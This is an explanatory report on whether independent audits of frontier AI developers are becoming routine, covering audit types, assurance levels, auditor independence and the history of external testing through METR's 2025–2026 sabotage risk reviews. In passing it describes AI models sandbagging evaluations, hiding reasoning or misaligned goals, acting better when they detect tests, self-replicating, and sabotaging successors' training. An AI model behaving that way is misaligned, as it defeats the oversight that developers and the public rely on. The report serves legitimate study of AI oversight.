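# Are Independent Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Systems Becoming Routine?

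## What counts as an independent audit of a frontier AI system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish policies on the risks that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, be stolen, or act in ways nobody intended. An independent audit is one way for outsiders to check whether a company is handling these risks as it claims.

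Definitions of a frontier model vary. US state legislators include any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They prefer performance because it tracks risk more closely than the size of a training run does. The two definitions may cover different models, since a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

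### Why public documents are not enough

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing what the model can do, what could go wrong and which tests the company ran. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the result would hold elsewhere, and that a reader cannot tell whether someone softened a bad finding or left it out. Some cards mention outside testers without naming them, as Google DeepMind's often did as of January 2026.

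Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a safeguard works would also help people get around it. But the reasons for secrecy are likely to grow along with the risks. A company may use its most dangerous model only in-house, where the public cannot try it, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because the people who want to release a model decide whether it is safe to release. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy expect outside review to ease that conflict and bring in expertise the company lacks. They also warn that it is notoriously hard to build an evaluation that measures what its designers want it to measure. An outside auditor who has access to the company can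 therefore still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Six activities that people call audits

Third-party assessment is the umbrella term for any examination of a model or developer by an outside body. It includes at least six activities.

A benchmark test is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes automated tests as repeatable, with no human directly judging each item and often another language model doing the marking. The criterion is the answer key. The tester typically needs only the API, the interface through which outside programs send a model text and receive its replies. However, sending questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, which could then train on them. The developer could instead hand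 over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but this almost never happens, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter that covered a pilot test of Google's Gemini on prompts hidden from Google.

Benchmark scores also depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Testing a model that works with tools takes more than prompting. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it now wants testers to disclose which tools the model had, what software surrounded it, how they drew out its best performance, what resources they had and how they checked the results.

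Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier developers, covers what red-teamers need: a model with realistic safeguards, notes on weaknesses already known to the developer, and a clear policy on which content is unacceptable. The policy provides the criteria for judging the model's outputs. Red-teamers can show that the defences are weak with one easy break-in, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that the defences are strong, since a more skilled or more patient attacker might still succeed.

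A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities or behaviour shortly before release. The testers may run benchmarks, red-team the model, or do both. They may measure it against the danger thresholds in the developer's frontier AI framework (its published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks) or use their own measures. Testers can get much more access than the public does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups testing GPT-5 received early versions of the model, some without safeguards, and several could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch, and that developers sometimes changed the model during testing. Even so, tests by government institutes in the UK and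 US have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

In a review of a risk report, the outside reviewer mostly reads documents. The report is the developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists typical faults, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The reviewer needs internal documents and someone to answer questions, but may never use the model. OpenAI used a similar method in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to release to the public. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups could have repeated that work, so OpenAI had outside groups criticise the method over several weeks instead. It changed the final procedure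 in response and recorded its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Any such review is limited because documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

A compliance audit is narrower and checks whether the developer did what a law or its own published policy requires. The criteria are therefore written down before the audit begins, and the evidence is mostly release checklists, approval logs and interviews with the staff responsible. Passing does not show that the models are safe, because a developer can fully comply with an undemanding policy. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have a safety policy of some kind.

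In embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both hosted such evaluators in autumn 2026. Embedding is a form of access and has no criteria of its own. An embedded evaluator might carry out any of the other five activities, or look for problems without a set plan, which may well be more valuable.

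*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, by Buck of the safety research group Redwood Research, makes a distinction that cuts across all six. It separates generating facts (can this model write a working exploit?) from analysing evidence (given everything known, is the company's conclusion sound?). Benchmarks and red-teaming generate facts, while a review of a risk report analyses evidence. Buck thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both, and criticises the auditing literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, for conflating them. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that a lead auditor can hire specialists for the testing and take responsibility for the overall judgement.

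### What Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit

Here, an audit is an outside body's check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information and ending in a reported conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing similarly but set a higher bar. Their definition requires auditors to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks must be rigorous and rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from wider demand for them, though the paper also openly acknowledges how little current practice meets its definition.

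An independent audit of a frontier AI system mainly examines the company that develops it. An accurate test of one model can still mislead, because a developer runs many models at once and the riskiest may be an internal version the auditor never saw. A small change, such as giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter, can also make last month's finding obsolete. And a company may defend its public product well but store the model's weights on a poorly secured server.

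Since no auditor can check everything, one proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. The level describes the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Auditors can also have different access to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights.

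| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the company | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and the option of switching safety filters off | Written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use | Detailed safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
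| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are guesses, with very high stated uncertainty. The levels differ most clearly in how much the auditor still takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor trusts nearly everything the company states. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing through the API turned up no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody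 is actively lying. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity, and its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given some investment. They suggested, with little confidence, that AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

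It is debatable whether AAL-1, the lowest level, counts as an audit. The authors concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as one under the standards of some other fields. They also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, but they count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. The most sensible reading is probably that the scale starts at AAL-1, but an audit of the company in their full sense starts around AAL-2.

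### The developers' own account

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments into three types by what they do for the developer. In confirmation assessments, outsiders check the developer's existing work by rerunning tests, examining the method or reviewing the whole argument. In robustness assessments, they apply their own methods, such as red-teaming. In supplementation assessments, they provide skills or staff the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design an internal test.

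Confirmation corresponds roughly to verification in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, and robustness to evaluation. Supplementation has no counterpart there, nor should it, since a specialist who helps build a company's test is not checking the company. The two accounts also differ on who decides the terms of an assessment. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors when and as deeply as they judge useful, and share only the minimum information necessary. The Forum even allows that sufficiently independent internal staff might perform an open-ended assessment, whereas Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit team can never be independent enough on its own. The Forum expressly leaves broader auditing and regulatory compliance out of scope, so these differences don't make its account wrong on its own terms, but a developer could follow it fully without ever undergoing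 an audit.

### What independence requires

Readers of an audit report usually have to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. It can be the only way to tell the public anything about a trade secret, but it works only if readers have reason to trust the auditor.

Financial ties are the obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They don't extend the ban to the whole team because so many experts own stock in frontier companies that doing so might leave too few auditors. An audit firm also shouldn't depend too heavily on one client. Other professions become concerned when a single client supplies 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but that limit may be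 unworkable for AI auditors, who have only a handful of possible clients. The standard warning about financial dependence is Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

An auditor's pay must also not depend on the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on their findings. This condition is the easiest to meet, but it is fairly weak, because an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to find ways to pay auditors without the money passing through the audited company, and called for progress by the end of 2026.

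The auditor also needs to be free to choose the tests, decide what counts as failure and widen the inquiry when something odd turns up. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Buck sees a drawback in this. The rating project AI Lab Watch initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. But if assessors just make their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by keeping quiet. For an audit, the adverse inference seems the better rule, as long as the auditor states that it is based on a refusal.

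Freedom to publish is harder to secure. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors had to get written approval before publishing their work, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and others did publish reports under such terms, but a right of approval still allows a company to block publication. Redaction rights, which allow a company to remove particular information from an assessor's report, are narrower. Brundage and colleagues accept them if the company's board sees the full report, the auditor attests that the public summary is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over what to cut.

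### When an audit is routine

An audit could meet all of these conditions and still be a single, voluntary exercise at one company. Brundage and colleagues described outside assessments at the start of 2026 as voluntary and limited to a few developers. Most, they wrote, were one-off snapshots made with the access any user has, and reporting terms varied by contract. Five tests of whether audits have become routine follow from that description.

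1. Share of developers covered. Most frontier developers undergo audits, including those that would rather not. If only the careful ones take part, they bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the rest.
2. Regularity. Audits recur on a timetable, or after set events such as a major release or a serious incident, without a fresh negotiation each time.
3. Depth of access. Auditors see non-public information, to at least AAL-1 for every developer and AAL-2 for the leaders.
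4. Freedom to publish. The auditor can make an unfavourable conclusion public, and the developer can do no more than redact specific details.
5. Withdrawal. The developer cannot end the arrangement at will. A law can secure this, as Illinois intends with the annual audits it will require from 2028, and so in principle can a long contract with penalties.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield hires a non-profit called Osier to review its risk report before every major release. Osier gets six weeks each time. Its staff read the unredacted report, test the model with the safety filters off, examine the release records and interview a dozen employees. The fee is the same whatever they find. Larkfield has done this for four releases in a row. But the contract requires Osier to get Larkfield's written approval before publishing, and either side can leave with thirty days' notice.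 Two of the other seven frontier developers in this hypothetical industry have similar arrangements.

The arrangement does well on regularity. It meets AAL-1 for depth and part of AAL-2, which is enough unless Larkfield is among the leading developers. It fails on publication and on withdrawal. Coverage is measured across the industry, so no single review can change it, and three of eight developers is not a majority. Suppose Osier finds at the fifth release that the safeguards do not work, and Larkfield withholds its approval, gives notice and releases the model. The public could read the four earlier, favourable reviews but could not find out that a fifth had taken place.

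## How often did developers accept outside audits before late 2025?

No real company had an arrangement like Larkfield's in 2023. OpenAI seemed to be heading towards one that February, when it wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later in the year. Fifteen months later, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), by the rating project AI Lab Watch, reported finding no such detail except OpenAI's mention that it had shared GPT-4 with one outside group.

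Developers did let outsiders test their models between 2023 and late 2025, though, and this was not very rare. Whether the rate of outside audits was near zero depends on how many of those tests count as audits.

### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

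The team looked for signs of what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to acquire resources, copy itself and improve itself without human help. It turned GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude into agents by adding software that let them carry out tasks over many steps. *ARC Evals new report* (2023) describes the work as a pilot study for the evaluations that larger models would need. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of these versions were highly unlikely to come close to the danger threshold, as long as they could not fine-tune the models (train them further).

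That result was reassuring, but OpenAI's system card acknowledged that ARC never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and in some cases solved problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, and ARC Evals had itself found that a developer's fine-tuning for unrelated purposes can significantly raise the abilities it tested for. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the released version until ARC had fine-tuned and tested it.

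ARC Evals also tested Claude 2 before its release in 2023. As far as AI Lab Watch could tell in May 2024, the group then had no special access to any developer's models for about a year.

### Promises to governments

In June 2023, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

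The following month, the leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks. Most reported keeping this commitment. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported a good deal of external red-teaming for Gemini and GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta reported some on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Microsoft said it was still building the capacity.

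But the promise was modest. AI Lab Watch estimated that external red-teaming typically meant several specialists each probing a model for about ten hours. A professional team evaluating dangerous capabilities might bring tests that took 10,000 hours to develop. Both figures are rough, but the gap would still be wide even if they were badly wrong.

Developers made what seemed to be a bigger promise at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* (2023) reported that nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to let government agencies test their next models before and after deployment. Ten countries and the European Union joined the arrangement.

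In a spring 2024 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's new AI Safety Institute access to any model before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules, and people at other labs worried that testing could leak trade secrets and slow releases.

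Readers of the newsletter weren't sure whether the companies had broken their word. One suspected that no such commitment had ever existed and that the story had become exaggerated as people repeated it. Another pointed to Sunak's speech and a government press release, and noted that none of the companies had denied making a promise when Politico asked, though that would have been the obvious response. Nobody could produce a written commitment. Most likely, the companies agreed to something in conversation and no one wrote it down. The Center for AI Safety then revised its opening paragraph to set out the evidence more carefully.

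### What the government institutes tested

The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its early access was limited. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included the institute, but only in safety-trained versions that the testers could not fine-tune. Ultra also had safety filters running.

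These restrictions matter most when a test finds no dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed knowledge of them, which someone who later bypasses the refusals could obtain. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that poor access can also lead evaluators to overestimate how dangerous a model is.

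The UK AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024. It declined to name the models it had tested or their developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024). The results showed that safeguards in general were weak, but readers could not use them to hold any particular developer to account.

Things improved over the next few months. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and had shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). METR carried out what Anthropic called an initial exploration of how well the model could act on its own. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a forum post about the release, speculates that UK AISI's access was as shallow as possible, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This is a guess based on what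 Anthropic left out, but a fair one, since Anthropic described its techniques for getting round the model's refusals as internal.

The two institutes then jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reports the results and names both the institutes and the model, and a technical report describes their methods in detail. As part of that work, US AISI developed a language-model grader to judge automatically how well the safeguards held up. METR also assessed the model independently, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* (2024).

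This was the most open outside testing up to that point, but the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is dated November 19, four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic may have used the results when it decided to release the model, while customers and the public had no comparable information for those four weeks.

UK AISI also lists a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model among its publications. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* profiled the institute after its change of name, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still the only popular models for which it had published performance tests. The institute had certainly tested others, so its published work understates how often developers gave it access, though outsiders can't estimate by how much.

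Both joint evaluations assessed how well models did technical work, such as biological research and software development, and how easily someone could misuse the models. Neither examined the developer itself.

### Why METR said it was not an auditor

In May 2024, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that "we should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It was correcting many people's belief that it oversaw the leading labs and would raise the alarm if it saw something frightening.

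METR called the early tests informal pilots or research collaborations, for three reasons that correspond closely to the conditions for an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR added that it was talking to frontier companies about becoming a third-party evaluator with formal arrangements and guaranteed access, but had no such arrangement yet.

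A non-profit that depends on its reputation has every reason to let people overrate its influence, so a denial from METR is good evidence.

People disagreed about whose fault this was. In an online discussion later in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no third party able to perform a strong audit, citing METR's own disclaimer. Third-party audit felt to them like "a fabricated option", meaning a choice that looks available but isn't. In the employee's view, Anthropic had done what it could by committing to seek outside experts' feedback on its capability and safeguard reports and to fund new evaluators.

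A critic replied that METR's complaints were about secrecy and poor access, which Anthropic had the power to fix. A METR member then partly agreed with the employee, saying that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every top lab's models at short notice. But the member thought the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint, especially on less demanding kinds of scrutiny, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, working through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside a lab to observe.

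A third explanation, which labs rarely gave in public, comes from a commenter on AI Lab Watch's post, who recalled someone at one of the companies complaining that external evaluators were very slow and that the company's own staff were far better at drawing out what a model could do. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, but probably true, if incomplete. Brundage and colleagues likewise found that outside assessors had only a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and specialised tools.

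METR's member seems more convincing about the kinds of scrutiny that take less work. A shortage of skilled testers can explain why many models went untested, but not why testers who did have time received models with the safety training left on, or why their contracts forbade them to publish. Sitting in on meetings didn't take a large team either, yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no developer hosted an embedded assessment of its internal systems until March 2026.

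### Deeper access in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI described much more external testing than there had been two years earlier. For GPT-5 alone, outside groups examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. OpenAI gave them some of its own results to show where capabilities had improved, and agreed where necessary to keep no record of their test data. METR and the security firm Irregular published reports on GPT-5, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, had published one on o1.

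OpenAI also ran what it calls expert probing. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, it gave a panel of biologists and other specialists a version of the model that refuses nothing, and had them work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. They rated how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI did this to check its claims about novices, who are the main worry because an expert can already do much of this without AI. It used the panel's scores in its assessment before both launches.

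All of this is OpenAI's own account of its conduct, and OpenAI chose the examples. It gave no list of releases that went ahead without outside testing.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed industry practice at almost the same time, as of December 2025, and were gloomier. They wrote that evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the model's internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained it. Their account of chain-of-thought access is close to OpenAI's in substance, although they listed it among the things evaluators rarely got. They also mentioned pilots that exposed the model's reasoning, but described them as short and narrow, with testers sometimes receiving a few fixed examples.

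The deepest outside audits reported before late 2025 were a handful of pilots with METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. Across all of these pilots, auditors got API testing, some internal documents, chain of thought, models without safeguards, private company assurances and one staff interview.

Everyday obstacles also made outside testing difficult. Companies set query limits so low that large tests became impractical. Some switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were busy, without telling the testers. Software faults appeared only after a test had run for hours. Testers had only days to complete many assessments.

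Participation was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators and tested each other's models in 2025. Google DeepMind used outside evaluators but disclosed less about them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. Even the better performers drew complaints. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models meant it was not meeting its testing commitments.

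### What companies promised in writing

Companies had meanwhile begun to publish frontier AI frameworks, largely because of another summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Governments there secured commitments from 16 companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (2024). A few more companies signed later. Twelve eventually published a framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers all of them.

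The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Its researchers based 65 weighted criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 10 percent means the framework barely mentions the subject, and 90 percent means it covers the subject in comprehensive detail. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers scored the frameworks initially, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

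Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. One criterion concerned external audit and review.

| Company | External audit score | What the framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance, plus outside advice on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews of procedure |
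| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks on security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside penetration testing and red-teaming |
| Microsoft | 10% | A remark on the value of external review |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% each | Possible use of outside expertise |

The top score, 90 percent, went to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose framework SaferAI helped to write, as the study discloses. G42's explicit commitment to annual audits supports the score, but a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to do well by SaferAI's criteria. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies away from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

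Anthropic promised only an audit of whether it had followed its procedures. The score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. Even G42's framework, which included an annual audit, would have allowed the company to keep the report private.

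The scores measure what companies promised, and Stelling and colleagues did not check whether any audit had taken place. They warn that a company might do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI also committed to external red-teaming of its safeguards, but in the final version, published by August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside red teams fuller copies of its publications.

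### Counting tests and audits

Nobody has published how often outsiders asked to audit developers, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated from public data. Developers don't announce the requests they turn down, and evaluators who hope for future access have little reason to disclose those refusals.

None of the available datasets measures how often developers accepted outside audits. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades companies on 33 indicators, and AI Lab Watch graded them on a broad range of practices. Both relied mostly on public information. *Audit Cards* (2025) came closer by examining 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how fully it covered each item on a list. Only 7 reports specified what the evaluators had to work with, such as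 their level of access to the model, computing resources and time. The researchers picked the reports by hand, so 7 in 20 is not an industry average, but the missing details mean that anyone sorting past tests by depth would often have to guess.

A minimum count of outside tests is still possible. Between March 2023 and September 2025, outsiders examined at least ten models before release:

- OpenAI's GPT-4, o1, ChatGPT Agent, gpt-oss and GPT-5
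- Anthropic's Claude 2 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

The true number is higher, perhaps much higher, because this list leaves out the models that UK AISI tested but did not name and most of the red-teaming that companies arranged under the White House commitments. All ten came from three developers, including two from Google DeepMind, which had promised very little. None came from G42, which had promised the most.

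Developers accepted either no outside audits in the strict sense before late 2025 or one, depending on whether the 2025 review of gpt-oss counts. METR does not count its own 2023 work as an audit. The joint government tests of 2024 used non-public access and led to published results, but they measured what a model could do, not whether its developer was following its own policy. In the gpt-oss review, outsiders saw unpublished drafts and criticised OpenAI's argument that the model was safe to release. They were checking a developer's claim, as auditors do, but they produced recommendations about a method, and OpenAI decided which to adopt and wrote up the outcome. The earliest case that Brundage and colleagues call an audit is METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, which they place at the lowest of their four levels.

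Brundage and colleagues note that some leading developers hired conventional security auditors, who check a company's handling of data against established standards such as SOC 2. The companies were already passing these audits, which suggests that the count of zero is not just the result of a strict definition. Auditors of catastrophic risk had little to check against, partly because the companies' own claims about their safeguards were too vague for anyone to verify.

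So "near zero" is accurate for audits of how developers handled their models' gravest risks, but far too low for outside testing, at least at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

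## What did outside assessors examine between October 2025 and August 2026?

METR denied being anyone's auditor in May 2024, but by August 2025 it was doing something much closer to an audit. Anthropic had drafted a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, and it asked METR to comment publicly on the argument. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors or undermining research meant to make them safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that might later follow from Anthropic's safety policy.

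METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in spring 2026 and assessed four companies together. Over the same months, the British and American governments tested models from American and Chinese developers.

### How the review of a risk report works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the method, in which the developer writes its argument first. Anthropic's report listed nine routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe and made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic shared a draft and its proposed redactions with a small team at METR. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but at first could not discuss the draft with the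 rest of METR.

Anthropic also shared nonpublic material, including a critique by its internal review team, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell short of the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR then sent Anthropic a questionnaire, its "assurance checklist", to ask whether Anthropic could confirm the assumptions METR wanted to rely on. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly suppress a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, and also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, which is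 a weak check, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

In the questionnaire, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence that it has none. METR could not verify some other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into each new model.

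METR broke the argument into separate claims and judged whether each had adequate information and sound reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. It rated a disagreement as minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion of Anthropic's report, significant if it raised real doubt about a claim but did not change the conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion. Anthropic revised its report after seeing the criticisms, and METR updated its review to match. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

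METR also examined how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. But METR had relied on some redacted material about how much the models differed in capability, so it recommended a public summary of that material, and Anthropic added one. This review of the redactions may be the most useful part of the exercise for readers who will never see the full document.

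Anthropic read the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. In October 2025 it asked for no changes, and METR understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not reviewing METR's opinions. Anthropic had broader rights in 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company could veto publication. METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

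### What METR concluded and what Anthropic changed

METR published its first review on October 28, 2025 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might in theory pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this scenario unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought during training, and Anthropic proposed steps in that direction for future models. This was the clearest effect on the company's practice, as opposed to its wording.

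The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6, which customers were already using. Anthropic shared its draft on February 11, 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was "uncertain" about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could tell artificial tests from real use and behave better in the tests. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and took this as a sign that there might be more.

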